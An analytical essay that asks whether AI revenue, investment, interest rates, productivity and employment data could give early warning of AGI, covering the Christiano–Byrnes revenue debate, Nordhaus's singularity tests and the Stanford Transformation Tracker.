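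Adjusting for quality can greatly change estimates of AI output. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimated that American AI production, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. Their estimate combines growth in computing capacity with improvements in chips and algorithms. Spending on AI computing rose only about 2.4-fold in 2025, so the implied price of a given amount of AI fell by about 90% that year. They propose separate "AI GDP" accounts to track this growth.

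Such accounts would be a useful record of how fast AI is improving, but they would not measure its benefits. Someone who already gets good answers from a chatbot may gain little from one that is twenty times as powerful. A 2,000% rise in AI production could therefore raise living standards only slightly.

### Late gains and invisible ones

Adoption lags, J-curves and regulatory delays postpone the evidence of AI's economic effects. Firms eventually reorganise, their earlier investment produces returns, and regulators approve the products. In a J-curve, official figures later overstate growth. Free services and unmeasured improvements in quality can hide benefits permanently, unless statisticians change their methods and revise the old figures.

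Official statistics can miss only so much output. Suppose true output doubled in four years while official output grew at 3% a year. The official figure would have risen by only 13%, missing about 44% of what the economy produced. Free chatbots and better diagnoses are unlikely to be worth that much while people still pay for food, housing and energy. An AI that provided so much for free would also take paid work from many people, as in the example of the lawyer, and those losses would appear in job and wage figures. Spence's argument works well for an improvement worth a few per cent of GDP a year, but is much less convincing for a transformation on the scale Christiano had in mind.

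Delay is a greater threat to the economic-warning argument because it has no such limit. AI could be able to double output yet add almost nothing to it because firms hadn't reorganised or regulators hadn't approved its use. The gains would eventually appear, but they would be too late to serve as a warning if AGI came first.

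## Revenue, investment and asset prices as earlier signs

Money can move before output does, because investors pay today for income they expect later. Suppose a company will earn nothing for four years and then $100 billion a year forever. An investor who wants a 10% annual return would value it today at

(100 / 0.10) / 1.10⁴ ≈ $683 billion.

If good news convinces the investor that the income will start two years sooner, the value rises to $826 billion, although the company still hasn't sold anything.

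Financial signs also avoid much of the delay in official statistics. Share prices and bond yields change within seconds, and large companies announce their spending plans months ahead. But these signs mostly reflect expectations, which can be wrong. Revenue is stronger evidence because customers are already paying for the product, often before it has made them measurably more productive.

### Christiano's revenue calculation

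In 2023 Christiano proposed using AI's revenue to judge between slow and fast takeoff. On the slow view, AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. The fast view implies a smaller amount, but its supporters rarely say how much smaller. For the fast view, Christiano guessed a range from $10 million a year, roughly what a team of ten might earn, to $10 trillion. He treated AI's peak impact before takeoff as equally likely to fall within each tenfold step of that range.

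That range contains six tenfold steps. By the time AI earns $1 billion a year, it has passed two of them, so the fast view gave only a two-thirds chance of its getting that far. The slow view treated it as certain. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds in favour of slow takeoff by 1 ÷ 2/3, or 3/2. For annual revenue of R dollars, the factor is

6 / (13 − log₁₀ R).

The table also shows what happens to someone who starts out thinking the two views equally likely.

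| AI revenue per year | Factor favouring slow takeoff | Probability of slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 60% |
| $10 billion | 2 | 67% |
| $100 billion | 3 | 75% |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 86% |

Christiano thought large general-purpose AI systems would bring in about $1 billion in 2023 and might reach $10 billion two or three years later. Their revenue has since far exceeded that. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion. The quarterly figures come from the company's amended S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

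OpenAI's revenue run rate was $40 billion a year in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Companies typically calculate a run rate by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve (Willison, 2026). Together, OpenAI and Anthropic bring in about $108 billion a year, which puts Christiano's factor just above 3.

The total is rough because it leaves out Google and every other developer, and Axios warns that the companies may not measure revenue in the same way. On a logarithmic scale, though, an error of 30% in either direction would keep the factor between 2.8 and 3.2. The choice of range affects the factor more. Christiano was willing to raise the upper limit to $100 trillion to be generous to the fast view, which lowers the factor to about 2.4.

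### Whether fast takeoff predicts anything about revenue

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expected a fast takeoff, rejected the calculation. He said his view didn't constrain how much money AI would make before AGI, so Christiano had no right to treat it as a prediction spread evenly over six orders of magnitude. He compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. He argued that it would be absurd to treat the law as giving equal probability to every half-life from a femtosecond to the age of the universe, and then count a measurement as evidence against the law.

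Christiano answered that Byrnes could hold whatever view he liked about AGI, but that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must expect weaker systems to have less than some amount of economic impact before AGI arrives, perhaps $10 trillion a year. They could believe that AI would almost certainly pass $1 trillion and then stall, in which case revenue of $100 billion would give them no reason to change their view. But Christiano asked what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion and rule out $10 trillion.

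Byrnes also thought the first $1 billion in AI revenue was too easy to predict. Translation was reportedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists had been using poor machine translation since the 1990s, so he thought AI was bound to earn that much somewhere. He accepted that people who hadn't expected language models to become so capable should change their minds, but he thought the revenue figure added nothing to what they could learn from the models themselves. Christiano replied that it had not been obvious in advance that the same kind of system could handle customer support, write marketing copy and help programmers.

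Both men can be right, because the factor depends on what a particular believer in fast takeoff expected. If that person gave AI a probability q of earning this much before AGI, the factor is

1/q.

A person who was 90% sure that AI would pass $100 billion should barely raise their odds of slow takeoff, since 1/0.9 is about 1.1. Someone who gave it one chance in three should triple those odds. Byrnes's argument from translation worked for $1 billion, but AI's revenue is now larger than his figure for the whole translation industry. His broader forecast is still compatible with $108 billion, because he expected language models to level off while still mostly assisting skilled people rather than replacing them, and that assistance can be worth a lot.

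Christiano acknowledged that evidence of this kind could only count against fast takeoff. He compared it to a disagreement between Alice, who thinks the world will end at the end of the year, and Bob, who thinks it could end at any moment before then. Every uneventful day makes Bob's view less likely, and it is fair to count this against him. But even if a fast takeoff were coming, people would steadily make small updates towards slow takeoff until it began.

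The calculation also doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive. High revenue shows that weaker systems can be valuable, which is the premise Yudkowsky attacked, but it would show this whether AGI were two years away or forty.

### The investment boom

Investment is much larger than revenue. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion in total over the whole year.

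| | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

Some of this money goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but most of the recent growth in spending comes from AI. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, thirteen times its annualised revenue, mostly on computing. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that the data centre boom could require 3.6% of American GDP every year through 2032, with companies borrowing a growing share of the money.

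Christiano suggested that AI's cost might be a better measure than its revenue, because technology companies may use AI themselves instead of selling it. If all the capital spending of the four companies counted as the cost of AI, his factor would be about 5. But companies are buying much of this equipment for customers they don't have yet, so the higher figure partly reflects a forecast of demand.

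Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, inferred that forecast from the spending by calculating how much more productive the AI industry would have to become for the investment to break even. Their data cover the same four companies and Oracle. The five companies' combined capital spending was $155 billion in 2022, and Wachter and Wachter expect it to reach $1,090 billion in 2027.

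The economists assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that in 2022 the companies were only replacing what wore out. The $155 billion they spent that year was then a quarter of the value of their equipment, which comes to $620 billion. In the economists' model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, so if productivity rises by a factor of m, the companies will want equipment worth $620 billion × m.

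From 2024 to 2027, they must replace a year's wear on the old equipment, expand to the new level, and then replace three years' wear on the larger stock. In billions of dollars, this costs

620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m].

Actual and projected spending over the four years totals $2,452 billion. Setting the two equal gives m ≈ 2.7, so the companies are spending as if AI's productivity had nearly tripled.

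Wachter and Wachter calculate that AI would raise GDP by about 5% by 2030, which is not enough to transform the economy. The gain is small because the AI industry began at only about 3% of the economy. They get much larger gains by assuming that AI has a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. One more jump would raise the gain to about 20%, and two would raise it to 58%. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so only the first 5% comes from the investment data.

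Even the figure of 2.7 is uncertain. The 2027 estimate makes up 44% of the total, and no company had formally announced its spending for that year. If 2027 spending only matched the 2026 forecast, m would be about 2.4. m also varies by company, from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

A larger problem is that the method measures what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter discuss two reasons managers could be spending too much. They could be caught up in a bubble, as telephone companies were when they laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. They could also be racing for the same customers. If five companies each build enough data centres to serve half the market, together they build two and a half times what the market needs, even if none of them is wrong about AI itself.

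### How little of the spending reaches GDP

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the data centre boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them was running at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. That is already more than was spent during the telecommunications boom of the 1990s.

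The gap is mostly due to imports. To calculate GDP, statisticians add up what a country spends and sells abroad and then subtract what it buys from abroad:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

If an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and American GDP doesn't change. Furman counted only spending above its earlier trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP, and assumed that 75% of it went to imports. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers, mainly builders. He then entered the figures into the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which also accounts for higher interest rates and other indirect effects.

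Rising share prices have made people wealthier and more willing to spend, and including this effect doubles Furman's estimate to 0.6%. His simulation deliberately leaves out any gains in worker productivity from AI, so it measures the effect of building data centres, not of using them.

In 2025 he had produced a much more dramatic number, calculating that American GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year without investment in data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). Subtracting that spending from the accounts doesn't show how the economy would have performed without the boom, because the country would also have imported fewer computers, and some of the builders and electricians would have worked on something else.

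Other estimates also show a large effect from imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists found AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, while net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) estimates that AI-related imports roughly cancelled out the contribution of AI investment in the third quarter.

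Servers imported from Taiwan cancel out in American GDP, but they add to Taiwan's GDP and therefore to world output, which Christiano's doubling test measures. Someone watching only American GDP would miss most of the boom's direct effect on production.

The boom has also displaced other investment. Furman finds that private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. In the past year, construction spending on factories fell by 22% after adjusting for costs. What an economy builds can therefore change hugely while the total grows at an ordinary rate.

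### Why AGI might raise interest rates

Bond markets offer a way to look further ahead through the real interest rate, which is the return on lending after inflation. A person who expects to be much richer has little reason to save and more reason to borrow. If most people expect this, lenders can demand a higher rate.

The standard formula comes from comparing a little consumption today with a little more next year. Let c₀ be consumption now and c₁ consumption next year. An extra dollar is worth less to a richer person, so let its value be c^(−γ), where γ measures how quickly the value falls. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and if γ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter. People are also impatient, and discount next year's benefits at a rate ρ. They are indifferent between spending and lending when

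c₀^(−γ) = e^(r − ρ) · c₁^(−γ),

where r is the real interest rate. If consumption grows at a rate g, then c₁ = c₀·e^g, and

r = ρ + γg.

With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 20% gives a rate of 21%. If γ is 2, the rates are 5% and 41%.

Expected extinction raises the rate too. Saving for next year is pointless if nobody will be alive to spend the money, so lenders want extra compensation for that risk. If people face a small chance h of extinction each year, the formula becomes

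r = ρ + γg + h.

A 5% annual risk of extinction adds about five percentage points to the interest rate. The rate is an unusual sign because it should rise whether investors expect AGI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either AI capable of transforming the economy was unlikely to arrive within those decades, or financial markets were badly underestimating it. In a later academic version, they used survey data from many countries and found that expectations of faster growth raise long-term real rates.

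A low rate is good evidence that investors don't regard imminent AGI as near certain, but it cannot rule out a modest probability. Suppose investors think growth will probably stay at 2% a year for the next ten years, but see a 10% chance that it will be 20% a year in the last five. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, a ten-year bond would yield 3% if they expected no boom and 12% if they were certain of one. A 10% chance of the boom raises the yield only to 3.6%.

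This happens because a bond's price is an average over the possible futures. Even if the payment were worthless in one future out of ten, the bond would lose only a tenth of its value. If investors give explosive growth or extinction a probability q, the most it can add to the yield on a bond that pays out in T years is

−ln(1 − q) / T.

For a ten-year bond, a 10% probability can add at most about one percentage point, while a 50% probability can add up to seven.

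### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since that argument appeared. Investors can observe them through the yields on TIPS, American government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. Ten-year TIPS sold at a yield of 2.438% at an auction in July 2026, the highest since 2008, according to 东方财富网's *美国10年期TIPS中标收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026). The ten-year real yield had reached 2.91% by 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), and Lange reported 2.95% a few days later (*10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

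Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that the rise in ten-year rates between February and September was mostly in real rates, so inflation does not explain most of it. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) describes three models in which higher expected short-term rates account for much of the year's rise.

Chow and colleagues would predict a move in this direction if investors were starting to expect AGI, but its size is unremarkable. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, a real rate of 2.9% corresponds to growth of 1.9% a year. The move also has a more ordinary explanation. According to Furman, the AI boom has added demand to an economy that already had full employment and above-target inflation, so the Federal Reserve has reason to raise rates. The companies building data centres also compete with other borrowers for money.

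The timing of expected rates fits the ordinary explanation better. In early December the two-year Treasury yield was 4.86% and the ten-year yield was 5.07%, before subtracting inflation. Together, they imply an average rate of roughly

(10 × 5.07 − 2 × 4.86) / 8 ≈ 5.1%

for the eight years after the first two. If investors expected AI to cause explosive growth in the early 2030s, they should demand much more for lending in those years than for lending now. They were demanding almost the same.

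### Why bond markets might miss AGI

Economists disagree about whether AGI would raise interest rates. Maresca (2025) found that expectations of transformative AI could push them up well before any technological breakthrough. A later paper by Maresca reaches nearly the opposite result. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% in the paper's main calculation, while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

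The simple formula assumes that everyone shares in the growth. If AI makes the owners of data centres rich and leaves other people without work, workers who expect this have a strong reason to save. They may accept a very low return on a safe bond, even though average income is about to rise sharply.

How much people save also depends on what they expect to be able to buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI is likely to invent a treatment that adds thirty healthy years of life, an extra dollar could be worth more after the invention than before, so people would save for the treatment.

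Uncertainty weakens the signal further. In Wachter and Wachter's model, under fairly typical assumptions about risk aversion, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point even when AI has come to dominate the economy. Much of the expected growth comes from rare, enormous jumps, which raise the average but do little to reduce people's wish to protect themselves in case the jumps never come. The extra return on shares rises by about three percentage points, but this is hard to use as a sign because nobody can observe it directly.

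Investors could also be wrong, and those who know better may struggle to correct the price. A trader who expects extinction can bet against bonds, but will profit only if other investors change their minds early enough for the trader to collect before it happens. If they pushed the ten-year real yield from 2.9% to 6%, a bond with a single payment in ten years would lose about 27% of its value, and the trader would make a large profit. But that requires widespread recognition that AGI is coming, and yields were supposed to provide a sign before then.

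Share prices have similar problems as an early sign of AGI. Furman calculates that seven companies building AI infrastructure account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Investors expect AI to be profitable, but their expectations about individual companies can change for reasons unrelated to AGI. Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value in a day in October 2026, even though revenue at its cloud business had more than doubled. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, links the fall to disappointing results and worries about Alphabet's search business.

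### Telling AGI from an ordinary boom

An ordinary technology boom could have produced all of these figures. Investment is the least useful for telling such a boom from the approach of AGI, because companies also spent heavily on railways and optical fibre without any prospect of AGI. The spending that Wachter and Wachter analysed would make sense even if AI became a very profitable industry and then stopped improving.

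Long-term interest rates could in principle better distinguish expectations of AGI from an ordinary investment boom. Borrowing to build data centres should raise rates mainly while the building lasts, whereas expecting AGI in the 2030s should raise rates for the 2030s. If real rates for distant years jumped by several percentage points while near-term rates barely changed, an ordinary boom would be hard to credit as the cause, although fear of government debt might have a similar effect. The absence of such a jump is only weak evidence against expectations of AGI, because a modest probability of AGI has a small effect on rates and may even lower them.

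Revenue is the most informative of the three, but it is still too low to distinguish the two cases. Byrnes put the information technology industry at more than $1 trillion a year, so AI could earn that much as another useful kind of software. Revenue of $10 trillion would be very different, because no single product has ever earned close to that much, and it is about what Davidson thought AI would be worth when it could do a fifth of the work people do.

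The amount of warning depends on how long revenue takes to grow from the first figure to the second. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026. If the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI kept growing that fast, it would pass $1 trillion in about a year and a half and $10 trillion about a year and a half later. If it only doubled each year, the two dates would be a little over three years apart. The slower path looks more likely, since Anthropic's growth had already slowed from 144% in the previous quarter. Even then, revenue only measures AI that companies sell, and a company that keeps its best model for its own research earns nothing directly from it.

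## What growth, productivity and job statistics show

Figures for growth, productivity and employment arrive later than asset prices and company revenue, but they record what has happened across the whole economy.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Before the current AI boom, the economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus asked whether progress in computing would eventually make economic growth accelerate without limit, which he called an "economic singularity". In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), he proposed six tests based on economic figures and applied them to American data up to about 2015. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and he kept that conclusion in the published article (Nordhaus, 2021).

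Computers improved enormously for decades without speeding up growth, so Nordhaus looked for signs that machines were replacing people and not just helping them. In his model,

growth in output = α·(growth in capital + growth in capital's productivity) + (1 − α)·growth in labour,

where α is capital's share of national income. To keep the model simple, Nordhaus counted only information capital, such as computers and software, as capital and grouped every other input with labour. In most of the official figures he tested, capital also includes buildings and ordinary machines. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between capital and labour. If σ is below 1, capital's share shrinks as capital becomes abundant, and progress in computing eventually stops mattering. If σ is above 1, the share rises towards 100%. Machines then produce almost everything, including better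 machines, and growth keeps accelerating.

The rise can take a long time. In the standard version of this model, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to

x^((σ − 1)/σ),

where x is the amount of capital per worker, adjusted for its productivity. Nordhaus ran a simulation with σ at 1.25, which makes the exponent 0.2. For capital's share to go from 40% to 80%, the ratio has to rise sixfold, so x has to rise by a factor of 6⁵, or about 7,800. With capital's productivity improving by 10% a year, growth in his simulation took about 70 years to explode. He defined the singularity as growth of 20% a year, which is close to the 19% that doubles output in four years, and growth reached that level when capital's share passed 80%.

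| What Nordhaus measured | Why it should change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labour (σ) | Growth can accelerate without limit only if σ is above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | Better machines produce more from the same resources | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income | Machines do more of the work | Positive: up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
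| Capital relative to output | Machines accumulate faster than output grows | Negative: falling slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Computers and software improve fastest | Positive, but slow |
| Productivity gains that official figures miss | Hidden improvements in computing should appear as gains in the industries that use it | Negative |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line. Capital's share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate.

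Linear extrapolation works poorly for a process that is expected to accelerate. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. Capital's share would then be rising by almost four percentage points a year, eight times as fast as in Nordhaus's projection. The speed at which capital's share rises is therefore more informative than how far it still has to rise.

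Nordhaus thought that a world in which nearly all income goes to the owners of capital was far off and that it "will flash warning signals", giving people time to consider how to organise it. That is plausible if machines gradually replace workers across the economy. But Yudkowsky thinks AI will become decisive before it has replaced many workers, in which case none of the six figures would need to change first.

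### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) revises Nordhaus's list and provides monthly readings for the United States. Its Transformation Tracker has 12 indicators, some of which cover three of his original tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital.

The researchers dropped each of the others for a different reason. Timely and consistent estimates of σ are hard to maintain. The ratio of capital to output could rise or fall, because machines might at first accumulate faster than output grows, but each machine should produce more once it no longer needs workers. Nobody regularly publishes estimates of the productivity gains that official accounts miss, though the lab plans to add its own.

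The new indicators include output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy consumption and electricity generation. Two others measure how much of a product's price goes to capital across its supply chain. Suppose a factory sells a device for $100. It buys $60 of parts, pays its workers $10 and keeps $30 for the owners of its machinery. If half of the money spent on parts eventually goes to capital at the suppliers, capital receives another $30, which brings its share to 60% of the device's price. If capital's share reached 100%, machines could make more machines without any human work.

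To grade an indicator, the researchers estimate its trend and normal fluctuations up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. They then simulate how it might have behaved after 2019 if the trend had stopped in 2010 and only the fluctuations had continued. They compare the indicator's latest one-year average with these simulations. An average at or above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of transformation, at or above the 95th as strong evidence, and at or below the 20th as evidence against it. Anything else is neutral.

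The readings on 1 July 2026 were:

| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral (6) | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; capital's supply-chain share in electronics; the highest such share in any industry; energy consumption |
| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
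| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business capital |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gives seven neutral, three mild and two strong readings for May. Between the lab's June version of *Tracking the economic singularity* and July, only the grade for real interest rates changed, from neutral to mild. Real rates have risen further since then.

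Both strong readings come from trends that predate current AI. They closely match the two tests that Nordhaus marked as positive using pre-2016 data. He also noted that some economists attributed much of the rise in capital's share to housing or measurement error.

An old trend can count as strong evidence because the simulations assume that it stopped in 2010. For example, a share might rise by 0.3 percentage points every year and fluctuate around that line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. By 2026 it would be 4.8 points, or 3.2 standard deviations, above its 2010 level, even though nothing unusual had happened. It would have passed the mild threshold in about 2014 and the strong one in about 2018, years before ChatGPT. The researchers chose this method deliberately because they regard a trend that continues as evidence. That makes sense for judging whether the economy is gradually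 coming to depend more on machines, but not for detecting a change that AI has caused.

Chance can also produce positive readings. If 12 unrelated indicators were fluctuating around their 2010 levels, two or three would typically be at or above the 80th percentile. Excluding the two old trends, four of the other ten had reached that mark, compared with about two expected by chance. Data centre construction could account for much of the difference, because it requires computers, electricity and borrowed money whether or not AI has made anyone more productive yet.

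The readings for output and productivity growth, which matter most to the economic-warning argument, were neutral. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation, but less than two weeks later its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, helped organise a statement calling for urgent preparation. According to the lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the statement, whose supporters included sixteen Nobel laureates, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.

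### Productivity

Economists use two main measures of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is the part of growth that remains after they account for both labour and capital:

productivity growth = growth in output − α·growth in capital − (1 − α)·growth in labour.

Capital here includes buildings and machines. If output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours worked by 0.5%, and capital's share of income is 40%, total factor productivity grows by 1.1%. Labour productivity grows by 2.5%, partly because each worker has more equipment. A boom in server purchases can therefore raise labour productivity even if firms are no better at using what they have.

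American productivity growth has risen in recent years. Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists who also studied AI adoption, think the rise mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They judge that AI has had a small effect on total productivity so far, but they expect the effect to become large and persistent. Alex Imas's March update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* was more positive.

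The timing supports the Federal Reserve economists' account of how the rise began. It is weaker evidence about why the rise continued, because AI could be sustaining a recovery that would otherwise have faded.

Small gains are hard to detect. Suppose productivity growth normally varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1.5/√n, if the years are independent. A lasting rise of r points exceeds two standard errors after

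n = (3/r)²

years. A rise of half a point would take 36 years to detect this way, and a rise of one point would take nine. A rise of five points would stand out within the first year. Neutral productivity figures in 2026 are therefore weak evidence against a modest benefit from AI, but strong evidence that an economic transformation on Christiano's scale had not yet reached American output.

### Measuring automation directly

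Robin Hanson's proposal to track the automation of American jobs would avoid some of these problems. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he described O*NET, a database that divides American work into about 800 types of job. Over the previous 20 years, people had rated how automated each job was on a scale from one to five. Hanson found that about 25 ordinary features of a job explained half the variation in these ratings, and that this pattern had hardly changed over that period.

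An automation revolution should disturb that pattern. Machines might start to take over different kinds of work, or automation might begin to affect pay and employment in new ways. Hanson suggested a tracking system so that people would know when to prepare for AI, which he then thought was at least a century away.

*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) analysed 1,505 expert reports on 832 types of job from 1999 to 2019. According to Hanson's summary on his blog Overcoming Bias, *No Recent Automation Revolution*, the kinds of jobs most likely to become automated had not changed, and the overall level of automation had seen no net rise. Pay and employment did not tend to rise or fall in jobs that became more automated.

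The ratings may have hidden some of the change. Someone who called a job "highly automated" in 1999 might have called the same job "moderately automated" in 2019, after getting used to better machines. Hanson acknowledged that language habits could have this effect. The database also does not separate AI from other automation, and he thought most automation had nothing to do with AI research.

The study had fewer than two reports per type of job over two decades, so a measure built this way would respond slowly. Its data also end before generative AI, which makes it a baseline for later comparisons. Overcoming Bias' *Automation* concludes that continued tracking may later reveal a revolution. Even a better measure would cover only effects AI has already had. Hanson told his interviewers that such a measure would not track "extreme tail possibilities", and a sudden takeoff is one of those.

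### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records provide much faster and more detailed evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. The economists divided occupations into five groups according to how easily language models could automate their tasks.

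They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and it rose by about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 had a different experience. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore

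1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Firms opened the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and base pay did not adjust. This kind of decline is easy to miss because it does not cause a wave of layoffs.

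The gap is also small compared with the whole workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in a similar ADP sample, and 57% of young workers in the study were in the two most exposed groups. If employment in those groups had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment would have been higher by only

0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.9%.

Someone watching the national unemployment rate could easily overlook it.

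Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe these patterns without claiming that AI caused them. The best evidence for AI's involvement comes from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users hand whole tasks to Claude. Where this kind of use was one standard deviation higher, the change in young people's employment was about ten percentage points worse, and the association was weaker for older workers. Employment did not fall in the same way in occupations where people mostly worked together with Claude.

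Education is the biggest complication. The economists compared the occupations most and least exposed to AI at firms with records going back to 2018, and adjusted for other differences between those occupations.

| Adjustment | Young people's employment growth in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 |
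| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The last estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to +3, so the true difference could be zero. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a job, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of AI's real effect from the estimate. The regressions cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

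Exposed occupations had also followed a different path from other occupations before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors answer that young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was not just a correction. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) locates most of the discrepancy in education, health care and public administration.

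### Evidence from other studies and countries

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. This timing weakens the case that AI caused the declines, because ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022, and few American firms were using AI even in autumn 2023.

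The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reviews several studies that try to identify the cause of the decline in junior hiring. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted AI cut junior employment sharply compared with other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its workers to use AI. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the decline. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment in the United States.

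The Danish result is a serious problem for the simple explanation that each firm replaces its own junior staff with AI. It is less of a problem if firms stop hiring because they expect better AI soon, or if workers use AI without encouragement.

Findings from official institutions are also mixed. The Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

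Hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI seems to have weakened in several countries, but how much of the decline AI caused is uncertain. Even if AI caused all of it, the decline would not show that AGI was near, because software that handles routine junior work well could produce the same pattern and then stop improving. A better sign of approaching AGI would be a decline that spread to experienced workers and to jobs where people now use AI only as an assistant.

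### Growth of 10% as a benchmark

Some industry leaders prefer a single threshold. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that the real benchmark for AI was economic growth of 10%. This benchmark is useful because it is hard to reach through publicity or good test scores. Several years of such growth across the rich countries would be strong evidence of a fundamental change.

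A single country could meet the growth benchmark for reasons other than AI. China grew at about that rate for decades while catching up with richer economies, and American output grew by more than 15% a year during the mobilisation for the Second World War. The benchmark would need to exclude catch-up growth, wartime production and recoveries from recessions.

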